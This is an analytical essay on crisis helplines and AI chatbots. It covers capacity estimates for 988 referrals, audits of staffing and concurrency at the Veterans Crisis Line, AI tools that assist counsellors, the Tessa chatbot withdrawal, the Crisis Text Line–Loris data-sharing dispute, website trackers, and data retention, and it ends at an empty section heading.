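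In September 2025, OpenAI also introduced alerts to parents for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The alerts followed a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. Alerting a parent can help because a parent is often in the same building and can stay with the child all night. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and others may stop writing about suicide once they know who could find out. A company should check whether alerts have this second effect, and should let reviewers hold back an alert and find another responsible adult when the conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous.

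OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might refer threats to other people. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an exception for users under 18. If the company could not reach a suicidal teenager's parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

There are good reasons not to send the police to an adult on a chatbot company's judgement alone. Most of the flags from its software may be false alarms, and a reviewer reading a transcript can't ask the user questions. At Crisis Text Line, a supervisor decides whether to call the emergency services while a counsellor is still talking to the person and trying to agree a safety plan. A chatbot company could move closer to this by offering to connect the user to a crisis counsellor and keeping the chat open until one answers.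 The counsellor could then judge whether anyone needs to visit.

### Whether 988 could take the referrals

If chatbots became better at referring people, crisis services would need enough counsellors to answer them. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Suppose that the number is one million, that a fifth of them are in the United States, and that one in ten of those follows a referral to 988 each week. The one-fifth share is an assumption, as is the one in ten. The number of extra contacts would be

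1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20,000 a week.

The 988 Lifeline received about 673,000 contacts in July 2025, or roughly 152,000 a week, so the referrals would add about 13%, close to its recent annual growth. But people who have been typing to a chatbot may prefer to keep typing. If they all chose text or web chat, those channels would receive about 40% more contacts.

At 40 minutes each, 20,000 written conversations would take about 13,300 hours a week. That is the full working time of more than 330 counsellors, if each handles one conversation at a time and takes no breaks. These conversations would also be harder than the average 988 conversation, since many people contact 988 about problems other than suicide.

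The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only a tenth of the users were American, there would be 10,000 extra contacts a week. If a fifth were American and three in ten followed the referral, there would be 60,000, about 40% of what 988 now handles. The example may overstate the load, because some of these people already use 988 and ChatGPT's figures probably count many of the same users week after week. But it leaves out every other chatbot and people who would contact 988 after a false alarm.

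In 988's worst months, about 18% of texters gave up before anyone answered. At that rate, 3,600 of the 20,000 would leave without reaching a counsellor, even if the extra demand did not lengthen the queue. A chatbot company planning to make its referrals more prominent should therefore warn the crisis services first. It could also introduce the change a few states at a time and slow down if waiting times there begin to rise.

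## Staffing and supervising the service

Referrals from chatbots would reach crisis services that already struggle to hire enough people. AI companies also have to decide how to staff the review of serious alerts. Crisis services have tried several staffing models, and auditors have looked closely at how the Veterans Crisis Line manages its text and chat work.

### Volunteers, paid staff and backup centres

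At Crisis Text Line, volunteers train for 30 hours and then answer texts under supervision. The Veterans Crisis Line employs paid counsellors, who take classes and then answer calls while an experienced colleague observes. Those who go on to answer texts and chats take two more courses, which include conversational writing, and are observed again. The local centres that answer 988 also mostly use paid staff. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 centres, found that 74% had only paid counsellors, 25% had both paid counsellors and volunteers, and one centre had only volunteers.

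National backup centres answered about 58% of all texts to 988 between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO, although the local share rose from 5% to 43% over that period. Backup counsellors may know less about services near the person, a drawback KFF points out for calls.

Mishara, Daigle and colleagues, in *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help by volunteers*, listened to calls to test whether volunteers help people less than professionals do. At five centres in Quebec, 90 volunteers and 39 paid staff answered 1,206 calls, with no significant difference in outcomes. In the United States, centres staffed by volunteers did better than those staffed by professionals. The volunteers assessed risk more often and showed more empathy. But that comparison was between whole centres, so better management could explain the difference.

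Helpers' experience seems to matter more than whether they are paid. Hoffberg and colleagues report that in Quebec, suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls with helpers who had more than 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2% of calls with less experienced helpers. A full-time employee can reach 140 hours in about a month. A volunteer working four hours a week needs 35 weeks, and many may leave before then.

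Hours worked may also explain why volunteers were more likely to send emergency services without the caller's cooperation. When US callers were at imminent risk, volunteers had 2.3 times the odds of doing so. Those odds fell by 8% for every four extra hours a week that helpers spent answering calls.

All of this evidence comes from telephone calls. Nobody assigned callers to volunteers or paid staff at random, and the Quebec researchers reached only 8.7% of callers a week later, so their result is mainly about the call itself. Text could suit volunteers better than the telephone because a supervisor can read along and step in before a reply goes out, or worse because a volunteer may have to answer two people in crisis at once.

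### Two conversations at once

The most detailed public account of concurrency is GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), which covers the four years to September 2024. Concurrency lets a counsellor answer one person while waiting for another to reply, which usually takes two to five minutes, according to the line's managers. The target for a day shift was 30 text and chat counsellors, who could serve 60 people at a time instead of 30 if each took two conversations.

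Counsellors were allowed to handle at most two conversations at once. They handled 8% of texts and 12% of chats alongside at least one other conversation, and GAO found more than 1,500 instances of counsellors exceeding the limit in chat and more than 500 in text. A new chat platform has enforced the limit since August 2024, but the text platform had no such control.

People whose counsellor was already in another chat waited about a minute for a first reply to a text, compared with less than 30 seconds for others. They also abandoned 5% of chats before getting a reply, compared with 2% for others. Handling several chats at once may not have caused all of this difference, because counsellors do it when the service is busy, and people wait longer at busy times anyway.

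GAO also surveyed the line's counsellors in mid-2024, and 484 of 946 responded. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, excluding people who skipped it or to whom it did not apply.

| Statement | Phone | Chat | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| My workload is manageable | 56% | 35% | 65% |
| I have enough time to write my notes | 66% | 26% | 68% |
| I have enough time to reset between contacts | 37% | 19% | 60% |
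| My workload can make it hard to be fully present | 32% | 52% | 36% |
| I feel burned out | 53% | 46% | 37% |

Chat scored badly and text did not, though mostly the same people rated both, so writing to people in crisis can't be the whole problem. Counsellors blamed the way the software assigned chats. On one day in spring 2024, one counsellor handled 29 chats while five others handled one each. Managers replied that some staff had probably moved to the phones during the shift, but had not checked this.

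Counsellors also had to write their notes during chats and texts, whereas they got time to write them after a phone call. Managers later decided not to change this, because the pauses between replies leave enough time. That fits what the text counsellors reported but not the answers about chat, where counsellors may spend the pauses on a second conversation. The answers about chat predate the new platform, however.

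The new platform introduced a fault that could send chats to absent counsellors. When a counsellor did not accept a chat within 25 seconds, the software passed it to whoever had been listed as available longest. That could be someone who was on a break or had lost their internet connection. Two absent counsellors could receive the same chat in turn while the person waited. From August to November 2024, the software redirected 1,765 chats, 191 of them more than once. The platform now marks a counsellor as unavailable after one missed chat and alerts a supervisor. A chatbot company that hands users over to people needs the same protection.

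The Department of Veterans Affairs agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. By early 2026 it had introduced a better staffing forecast for text and chat, and counsellors could tell a supervisor when a conversation needed their full attention. According to GAO, the department aims to bring concurrency below 5%. One recommendation, on telling people about serious mistakes, remained open.

Concurrency did fall, to 5% of texts and 7% of chats in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). But counsellors answered only 89% of chats that year, down from about 98% in the earlier period, even though GAO describes answer rates as consistent with previous years. The change of platform may have altered how the line counts unanswered chats. Giving each person more attention may also have left fewer counsellors free for the next person, as one would expect if staffing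 does not grow.

### Difficult callers and quality checks

The Veterans Crisis Line has a separate phone unit for people who call very often or who threaten or abuse staff. The unit's counsellors take 32 hours of extra training. Until March 2024, these callers waited up to three minutes for the unit before the system tried other staff. The line then began sending them straight to the main phone staff whenever the unit was busy.

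The average wait fell from 16 seconds to 8 between March and September 2024, and fewer callers hung up. But main-line counsellors answered more than 6,000 calls meant for the unit in that time, and 84% of those counsellors lacked the unit's training. Managers had assumed that written instructions for each caller would be enough. After GAO recommended comparing the quality of the calls, the managers concluded that the unit's counsellors may get better ratings, partly because of their training. The line had 245 counsellors with this training by February 2026, up from 119 in July 2024.

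The managers had data on waiting times from the start and acted on them, but they had no comparison of quality until auditors asked for one. AI companies already collect response times and user ratings, so they could make the same mistake. However, the unit handles only phone calls, so its results are indirect evidence about people who text a service repeatedly.

To check quality, the line employs "silent monitors", who listen to calls or read conversations and rate them against 48 standards. Some standards are very specific. A counsellor who asks "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" fails, because the wording encourages the person to say no. If a monitor sees a danger that the counsellor has missed, a supervisor can step in. In October 2022, one caller hung up because the counsellor was not being conversational. The monitor alerted a supervisor, and the counsellor rang back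 to make sure the caller was safe. The line has about one supervisor for every ten counsellors.

In fiscal 2024, monitors failed counsellors in 2.5% of ratings for asking the basic suicide risk question, but in 18.9% of ratings for exploring the person's plan and intent. The failure rate for plan and intent fell to 5% the following year. Managers had been circulating short tips on the weakest standards, which may have helped, but the drop could also reflect a change in how monitors applied the standard.

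### Shortages, burnout and turnover

In a survey that Matthews and colleagues ran between May and July 2025, 102 of the 144 leaders who answered the question about ideal staffing (71%) reported that their 988 centre was understaffed. These leaders have an interest in bigger budgets, and each used their own definition of full staffing. The finding is also milder than it first appears, because only 9% found it very difficult to staff for the number of contacts, although 87% had some difficulty.

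Money was the most common obstacle, and 89% found it hard to get the resources to hire. LAist reports that California's largest centre handled 246,000 contacts in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, and that state legislators have asked for another $37 million for the state's centres.

Among centres with only paid staff, 86% reported trouble recruiting, compared with 66% of those with some volunteers. This was the strongest of four apparently significant results from 36 comparisons of this kind by Matthews and colleagues. Chance alone would produce about two. But using volunteers doesn't guarantee enough staff. Japan's national network of phone lines uses only volunteers, is chronically short of them, and answers a very low share of calls, according to *Relationship between Willingness and Psychological Characteristics of Suicide Prevention Telephone Counselors*.

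About half of the Veterans Crisis Line counsellors who answered GAO's survey felt burned out. Turnover reached 30% in 2022, then fell to 17% in 2024 and was 18% in 2025. Managers were not worried, because the figures included staff who had moved to other jobs within the department. Still, 18% of about 1,150 staff is roughly 200 people a year, and their replacements may start with little experience.

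Volunteers' distress is less widespread in the research that Matthews and colleagues cite. In one study, 18% of volunteers had moderate to high distress and 4% were likely to leave within a year. *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* reports that volunteers find satisfaction in helping others and friendship with fellow volunteers, but that abusive calls are a major cause of upset. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* includes a 1993 survey in which 80 volunteers rated their stress on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 30 before a shift, 50 during the hardest call and 34 afterwards. Stress was higher when calls were more urgent and when volunteers had spent longer on them.

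Federal job cuts in 2025 mostly spared the people who answer crisis lines. The Veterans Crisis Line had 1,149 counsellors in April 2026, compared with 1,162 in October 2024. The cuts reduced oversight staff more sharply. The federal office that coordinates 988 shrank from 24 staff to 18 during fiscal 2025, while contacts rose by 23%. The national hotline for new and expectant mothers lost four of the six officials assigned to oversee it.

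Organisations representing users told GAO that service had stayed consistent. That is reassuring about the first year, but problems from weaker oversight may take longer to appear. GAO could not establish how the workforce changed at the more than 200 local centres because they are independent employers.

### A backup service that took almost no calls

The Veterans Crisis Line paid about $11.2 million for phone backup that it did not receive between July 2022 and June 2023, according to VA OIG's *Review of Contracted Backup Services for the Veterans Crisis Line* (2026). The contract required the backup centre to take every call if the main system failed. It also required the centre to answer 10% of the calls that came through 988 even on ordinary days, so that its staff stayed in practice. During those months the centre received two calls, and its staff probably answered neither.

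The trouble began in 2019, when the department awarded the contract and officials recorded on a security form that the contractor would not hold sensitive data, although the contract required it to record every call. In 2022 a new subcontractor took over and planned to use a cloud system. Officials realised only then that it needed a security clearance, which could take a year or more. The subcontractor also hired more slowly than planned, reaching 50 staff eight months after its October 2022 target and never reaching the planned 92.

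The officials in charge knew by November 2022 that the centre could not take calls. The official monitoring the contract kept approving invoices on a colleague's advice, and in March 2023 rated the contractor's performance as satisfactory. The contracting officer was waiting for a decision from the crisis line, which wanted to keep some kind of backup until its own was ready. That internal backup already worked at a basic level, and VA OIG reports no callers who went unanswered because of the failure.

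Sending a backup centre some ordinary calls is a good safeguard because it tests the centre before an emergency. Here the call records showed the problem within weeks, but nobody with the authority to stop the payments used the records. A chatbot company that hires a contractor to review alerts should send it real cases from the first day and pay it according to the number it completes.

### What AI can do for counsellors

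Playing the texter in training exercises is the use of AI that replaces the least work done by people. The Trevor Project, a US crisis service for LGBTQ young people, introduced a simulated teenager called Riley for this in 2021. Trainees can practise at any hour, and a clumsy reply hurts nobody. The main danger is that the simulation teaches bad habits. A simulated texter who calms down whenever a trainee says something kind would leave trainees unprepared for people who don't. A service could test this kind of practice by checking whether volunteers do better in their first 140 hours with real people, when the Quebec results suggest they are most likely to do badly.

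AI could also review transcripts. The Veterans Crisis Line's monitors rated the counsellor's greeting in about 43,600 contacts in fiscal 2024, roughly one in 25. Software could review every contact. But false alarms would be a problem here too, especially for rare mistakes. Suppose the software catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. If counsellors fail to explore plan and intent in 19% of the conversations where they should, about 81% of the flags will be correct. If they fail to ask about suicide in only 2.5%, about 32% will be correct. So human monitors would still need to check flags for the rarer mistakes before anyone criticised a counsellor.

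Software can give a counsellor more direct help during the conversation. An experimental tool called Fathom displayed the main topics of a conversation at a glance, and counsellors preferred it to an ordinary screen when listing someone's problems. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021) describes a system meant to help counsellors who were stuck for a reply. It took the last five messages of a chat, searched 17,773 earlier chats from the Dutch helpline 113, and showed the ten most similar passages.

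In a test of the system, 24 interns, trainees and volunteers each replied to three difficult moments in simulated chats, with two minutes for each reply. They had the system's help for one, written advice from a senior counsellor for another, and no help for the third. On a scale from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful), the senior counsellor's advice averaged 1.46, while the system and no help both averaged −0.21.

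The search worked to some extent, since counsellors rated the passages it found as closer to the current chat than random ones. But they had to read old conversations and work out what applied under time pressure, whereas the senior counsellor told them what to do. The system also used a method of comparing words that is now very dated, and a current language model could directly write the kind of advice the senior counsellor gave.

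That might be more useful, but it would carry a different risk. The counsellors in the experiment mostly copied the senior's advice with little or no change. If they treated a model's suggestions the same way, they would catch few of its mistakes, and the service would get little human judgement despite having a human in the conversation. Salmi and colleagues had experts guess which kind of help the counsellor had received for each reply, so the experiment does not show whether any of the help improved the replies.

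The best-known attempt to replace helpline staff with a chatbot was at the US National Eating Disorders Association. In spring 2023 the association told its helpline staff, who had recently unionised, that the helpline would close. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a substitute. At the end of May, users published replies in which Tessa had recommended cutting calories and losing weight, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The association withdrew the chatbot almost immediately.

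Tessa had good evidence behind it, but only for prevention. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, its scripted course modestly reduced their worries about weight and shape. The trial did not test it with people who were already ill or with their families, whom the helpline served. The company running the software had also added generative AI, so users were no longer getting the version that researchers had tested.

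Tessa is poor evidence of how a current model would answer the same users, because the technology has changed so much, but the management mistakes are still easy to repeat. A service thinking of replacing its staff should test the system on the people those staff now help, and test it again after every significant change. It should keep the human service open until it has the results, since trained volunteers are hard to win back.

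### How many people it takes to review a chatbot's alerts

Human review sounds like a natural safeguard for a chatbot, but at the largest scale it needs an enormous workforce. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. That makes 1.8 million people a week. If each produces one alert, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on it and works 40 hours a week, the number of reviewers needed is

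1,800,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ÷ 40 = 7,500.

The centres that Matthews and colleagues surveyed had an average of 34 counsellors each. If the rest of the network is similar, all 206 centres together have about 7,000 counsellors. One company would need more reviewers than that, plus about 750 supervisors at the Veterans Crisis Line's ratio. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Alerts a week | Full-time reviewers |
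|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 7,500 |
| Each review takes three minutes | 1.8 million | 2,250 |
| Breaks, leave and training leave 30 hours a week for reviewing | 1.8 million | 10,000 |
| Reviewers see only the most serious one in 20 | 90,000 | 375 |
| The classifier finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 13.6 million | about 57,000 |
| As above, but the chatbot asks flagged users about suicide and reviewers see only those who say yes | 1.6 million | about 6,600 |

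False alarms have the largest effect on the number of staff needed. Having the chatbot ask a question first removes most of them, but it also misses more people in danger. Cutting each review to three minutes reduces the staff needed by more than two-thirds, though a reviewer may then see only the flagged message and not the conversation that explains it.

The example also assumes that alerts arrive evenly through the week, in which case the company would need about 1,800 reviewers on duty at any moment. If alerts arrive at twice that rate on a busy evening, it would need about 3,600 to prevent a growing backlog. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases within an hour, so it could not leave an evening's alerts until morning.

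A small team can plausibly do this work because few cases should qualify. If 1% of the 1.8 million users had named a contact, and one in 20 of their alerts was serious enough for review, there would be 900 cases a week. Reviewing them would take about 150 hours, less than it takes to staff one desk day and night. If every user named a contact, the same threshold would produce 90,000 cases a week, and the company would need 375 reviewers.

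Having people fully review every alert is therefore unrealistic for the biggest chatbots at present error rates, but reviewing the most serious cases is affordable. The reviewers will need support. They would read one alarming transcript after another, without the many conversations about loneliness or exams that a crisis counsellor has between the suicidal ones, and would never learn what happened to most of the people. If most alerts are false, reviewers may also come to expect false alarms and miss real emergencies. Supervisors could mix in old cases with known answers to see when a reviewer's attention is slipping and they may need a break.

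## Consent, storage and sharing of crisis conversations

Supervisors and reviewers can check a conversation only if the service has kept it. Text services have to keep messages for at least a while, because one counsellor may need to take over from another and a texter may come back hours or days later. They therefore hold millions of accounts from people in crisis. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding member of Crisis Text Line's board, recalls in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that insurers wanted the service's data and that many groups offered to buy it. The board refused to sell but let one company use the conversations, which led four years later to the best-documented dispute over crisis data.

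### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In 2016 Crisis Text Line began inviting academics to apply for access to its conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. Its website ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever." Tim Reierson, a former volunteer counsellor, traced later events through archived web pages, emails and public records. According to his *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024), the promise had gone from the site by 29 July 2017. Crisis Text Line created a for-profit company, Loris.ai, that November. On 10 January 2018 Loris, which planned to build customer-service software, received a licence to use the de-identified transcripts. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organisations.

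The board had been looking for steady income. Volunteers kept reporting that their training helped them at work, so Lublin proposed a company that would sell similar training to businesses. Crisis Text Line kept a large share in it and the right to a board seat. Some directors hoped for dividends or a profitable sale. boyd voted in favour in the hope that fewer people would need a crisis line if more people learned these skills, but has since called the vote a mistake.

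Loris last used the data in early 2020. That June, Crisis Text Line's staff raised serious concerns about how the organisation was run. The board froze the agreement while it dealt with those concerns, and planned to reconsider the agreement in 2022. When Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, Crisis Text Line had shared no data with Loris for about two years, but the agreement was still in place. Loris had also continued to advertise its link with the service. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes the company's August 2021 claim that analysis of "nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI.

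Crisis Text Line first defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. It said that it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and shared the remaining data only in secure environments that it controlled. It argued that Loris would make customer service more humane, and added that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had called Crisis Text Line "a model steward of personal data".

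EPIC (2022) replied that the quotation was out of context. The phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting Crisis Text Line's application for access to phone locations in emergencies. EPIC had discussed data sharing with academics but had not inspected the service's systems, and nobody had mentioned Loris. It objected to any commercial use of these messages, however well the service had scrubbed them.

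On 31 January, three days after the Politico report, Crisis Text Line ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received, as it announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, later asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

Crisis Text Line's main defence, that nobody could identify the texters, did not address EPIC's complaint that a company had used the words of people asking for help to make money. Trujillo (2025), the service's current chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the service never made money from personally identifiable information and gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris. Both statements can be true without answering EPIC's complaint, because the service would have profited if Loris had done well.

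Trujillo writes that Crisis Text Line required Loris to return or delete the data, but does not describe any check that Loris did so. If Loris had only ever worked inside an environment that Crisis Text Line controlled, the service could have closed Loris's access, and there would have been little left for Loris to delete. A provider that shares transcripts should be able to confirm for itself that they have been deleted, and its contract should cover anything the recipient has built from them.

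Crisis Text Line has not restored its old promise in its *Privacy Policy*. The April 2026 version allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". There is no sign that it has made another deal like the one with Loris, but the safeguard against one is the organisation's own judgement, as it was in 2017.

### Whether a link to the terms counts as consent

Everyone who texts Crisis Text Line gets an automatic reply with a link to its terms and privacy policy. The service told the BBC that all texters consent to them. Few people would read a legal document before telling a stranger that they want to die. Texters also can't refuse the terms and still get help from the service.

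This argument took place mainly in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* because the journal had published a 2019 paper on Crisis Text Line's data sharing with academics, and the service cited that paper in its defence. Reierson criticised the paper in an open letter in November 2021, about two months before the Politico story, but the journal's editors did not see the letter until February 2022. The journal published his commentary at the end of 2024 and three responses in January 2025.

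Reierson argues that a link to the terms cannot amount to informed consent from people in crisis, some of whom are children. The terms also gave Crisis Text Line control of the data for any purpose, so even a careful reader would not have learned what it planned to do. He points out that the transcripts also contain volunteers' words, which made him a research subject himself. His sharpest criticism is that the 2019 paper reported that Crisis Text Line had decided against creating a separate company for sharing research data, but did not mention that it had by then created Loris.

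In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues respond that they wrote only about non-commercial research. They accept that the terms could have been simpler, but stress that researchers also needed approval from a university review board, an independent committee that judges whether a study treats its subjects properly. They add that these boards often decide that work on de-identified data does not count as research on human subjects. This weakens their argument, because a board that decides this may never examine whether the texters agreed.

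Trujillo maintains that texters must consent to the policy to use the service, and that the policy now opens with a plain-language summary. The journal's editor, Eysenbach, takes a position between the two in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025). A link to a policy is not necessarily informed consent, but researchers can usually use de-identified data without such consent, and the 2019 paper also required outside review. In Eysenbach's view, the service's main mistake may have been promising never to share data commercially and then changing course.

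Even boyd, who oversaw research for the board, agrees with Reierson about the terms of service: "A ToS is not consent." The service therefore needs a different justification for its other uses of the data. boyd argues that supervisors and new counsellors learn what works from old conversations, and that it would be unethical to refuse to use them this way because the next texter would get a worse counsellor. Triage software that learns from earlier texters can be defended in the same way.

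This argument is convincing when the benefit goes to other people in crisis and the data stay inside the service, but it weakens as uses move further from those conditions. A university study may help future texters, but it also helps the researcher's career and gives more people access to the data. Software for handling complaints about late parcels helps texters only through money the service might earn from it. As a rough test before any new use, a provider could ask whether a texter who learned of it a year later would see it as part of getting help.

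Independent review is a useful safeguard, and Eysenbach praises Crisis Text Line for setting up an ethics committee of outside academics. But the committee reported to the service's own chief data scientist, and according to Pisani and colleagues, its members did not know about Loris, so they could not object to it. An AI company with an ethics board should therefore get the board's approval before sharing conversations with any new recipient or using them for any new purpose, and should let the board publish its objections.

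The dispute also changed what the journal expects authors to disclose. Several of the 2019 paper's authors had been unpaid advisers to Crisis Text Line and had not declared it. They argued that such roles were not a conflict of interest. The editors disagreed and corrected the paper, but *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025) recounts that they saw no reason to retract it or doubt its validity.

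### Shout's research and its change of legal basis

Britain's Shout faced similar criticism over non-commercial data sharing. In February 2022 the *Observer* reported that Shout had let researchers at Imperial College London analyse anonymised messages, although its website had once told users that it would never share individual conversations. Both Shout and Crisis Text Line said that Shout's data did not reach Loris. The research had a plausible public benefit, but it caused distrust because it didn't match what Shout had promised users.

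Shout now tells users that it may share anonymised data with academic partners, and that "as such" the researchers cannot access complete conversations. This doesn't follow, because removing names, postcodes and workplaces can leave nearly all of a conversation intact. A texter who writes that she is the only girl on the school wrestling team and that police arrested the coach last night gives no name, but her classmates would recognise her. boyd acknowledges that people might be re-identified even after scrubbing, which is why Crisis Text Line also limited researchers' access and forbade re-identification by contract. Services should describe such data as de-identified, not anonymous, unless they have tested whether someone who knows the texter could recognise them from it.

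Shout has also stopped relying on consent for its main service. Until November 2023, consent was its only legal basis for using personal information. The *User Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, instead cites Shout's legitimate interest in providing support and, for sensitive details such as health, a provision of British law for confidential counselling and similar services. Shout still asks for consent to its post-conversation survey.

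This is more honest than treating a desperate person's first text as agreement to a contract, but it means users can't withdraw consent and have to rely on other rights, such as the right to object.

### When to ask someone in distress

Before they start, a person in crisis mainly needs to know who will read their messages and when the service might send someone to their door. One or two sentences in the first automatic reply can cover this. Requests to use the conversation for research or publicity, or to share it with other companies, can wait until the person is safe. The service could ask after the conversation or the next day, and should treat no reply as a refusal.

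Waiting until after a conversation to ask for consent would make research harder. In the year that Gould and colleagues studied, only 22.5% of Crisis Text Line's texters answered its survey. If half of them had also agreed to research, scientists could have used the conversations of about 11% of texters, or 43,000 people. That is plenty for most studies, but the sample would leave out conversations that ended in an active rescue, from which researchers could learn the most about recognising an emergency.

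A reasonable compromise would let the service's own staff study all conversations for safety, under independent review, but require explicit permission before sharing text with anyone outside. Outside researchers who need conversations without that permission could run their analysis on the service's computers and take away only totals. Commercial use unrelated to crisis support seems to require at least clear consent from an adult who is calm, and EPIC would reject such use even with that consent.

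A 14-year-old who texts about violence at home can't safely ask a parent to approve a form, so requiring parental consent for the conversation would shut out some of the children in most danger. But the need to keep the service open to them doesn't justify using their words elsewhere without permission.

### Helpline websites that told Facebook

A crisis service can protect its transcripts and still reveal who has visited its website. The Markup's *Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity* (2023) tested the websites of 186 local centres in the 988 network in June 2023 and found the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that helps organisations advertise on Facebook, on 33 of them (18%). All 33 sent Facebook data showing that someone had opened the homepage. Many also sent data when a visitor tapped a button to call for help, and one included the button's text, "call or text 988", with a code that Facebook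 uses to match visitors to accounts.

Some sites sent names and email addresses from contact forms in hashed form. Hashing always turns the same address into the same string of characters, so a company that already has the address can recognise it. The non-profit that administers 988 responded that the pixel's data were encrypted, which protects them from eavesdroppers but not from Facebook, the intended recipient.

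The centres mostly seem to have done this by accident. One blamed a plug-in, and the director of another had never heard of the pixel. Others had installed it to recruit staff or raise money. *Tracker Installations Are Not* (2025), a study of 40,150 websites, makes these accounts more believable. It found that Google and Meta both encourage websites to collect data from forms, which Meta includes in its basic set-up steps, and that both companies make inaccurate claims about how well hashing protects privacy.

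The Markup found no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify a person seeking help. Meta forbids organisations from sending it mental health information and says it filters out any it detects, but it did not say whether it had filtered these data.

The Guardian's *Mental health websites sent vulnerable users' sensitive data to Facebook* reported similar sharing by British charities. In May 2026 a security website reported that the Dutch suicide prevention service 113 had used tracking tools on its site. Members of parliament then asked the health minister about software that recorded visitors' sessions and mapped their clicks, some of which was missing from the site's cookie policy (Hermans, 2026). According to Random Chaos, Google received data even on visitors who had refused cookies. The service said it had not shared the content of any conversations, and it switched off all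 its measurement tools.

*Mental health apps are collecting more than emotional conversations* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study of 25 popular Android mental health apps. The study found that every app had at least one tracker that its privacy policy did not mention.

Unlike most problems with crisis data, these are easy to fix. A service can keep outside advertising and analytics tools off every page where people seek help, and recruit volunteers through a separate site. After every redesign, someone should check what data the pages send, as the reporters did. An AI company that wants to know how many users open a helpline link can count the clicks on its own servers without reporting them to an advertising network.

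### How long to keep a conversation, and who may read it

Services differ in what they keep and how a person can remove it. The ChatGPT row gives OpenAI's standard consumer policy as of 2025.

| Service | How long it keeps identifiable records | What remains afterwards | How to delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Up to seven years | De-identified data, indefinitely | Text DELETE and confirm |
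| Shout | Up to seven years after the last contact | Anonymised data, indefinitely | Text LOOFAH and confirm |
| 988 Lifeline | At least three years; each centre sets its own limit | Depends on the centre | Depends on the centre and state law |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | De-identified data, and anything needed for legal or security reasons | Delete the chat or the account |

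Someone who texts Crisis Text Line at 14 could be 21 before it removes their details. Shout restarts its seven-year retention period with each contact, so a person who texts every few years may have a record that covers half their life.

Crisis services have good reasons to keep records. A counsellor who can see that someone texted last week about a specific plan doesn't have to make them repeat it. Supervisors need transcripts to find mistakes, and complaints are hard to settle without them. The 988 Lifeline uses identifiable information to investigate deaths that follow a contact. A service that can't produce the messages may never learn what went wrong, as happened at the Veterans Crisis Line. The family of the woman who confided only in ChatGPT had no explanation except the saved conversations.

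One reason to erase crisis conversations is that any stored transcript can leak. In 2020 a criminal who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes. A transcript could also surface in a custody case or a criminal investigation. People who fear this may say less, so counsellors may not learn of a danger they need to assess.

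Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the record. The full text is most useful in the first weeks, when the person may return and supervisors review the conversation. After that, a few lines on the person's risk and safety plan could serve a later counsellor almost as well. A service could therefore delete the full text after some months, keep the short notes for longer, and keep everything when there has been a death, a serious complaint or a rescue. Each service would have to judge how many months to allow, since nobody seems to have measured how often old transcripts help.

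More people may read these records than a texter expects. Shout hides phone numbers from its volunteers, but its clinicians can share details with the emergency services, and technical staff in New Zealand and the United States sometimes need access. 988 Lifeline warns that "confidential" does not mean "anonymous", and that in some states centres use personal information to submit insurance claims, which a teenager on a parent's insurance may not expect. Services should limit access by role and log each time someone opens a transcript, so that they can catch an employee who looks up a neighbour.

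Police and courts may also want the records. Crisis Text Line's and Shout's policies both allow them to disclose personal information in response to a "government request" as well as a court order. That wording lets them hand over data they could have refused to provide. Outside emergencies, a provider could commit to requiring a binding order, challenging orders that are too broad, telling the person concerned where the law allows it, and publishing how many demands it receives. Deleting records protects people better than any of these commitments, but a provider must not delete them once it knows a court is likely to need them.

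Deletion on request has limits too. Crisis Text Line can refuse if a legal demand or safety concern requires it to keep the data, and it can't recall de-identified text it has already shared. boyd writes that the service relied on counsellors to explain deletion to texters who asked, since few would find it in the terms. The closing message of each conversation would be a better place to explain it. That message should also include a reminder that the conversation is still on the texter's phone, which matters more than any server copy if a violent partner checks the phone.

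### What happens to conversations with chatbots

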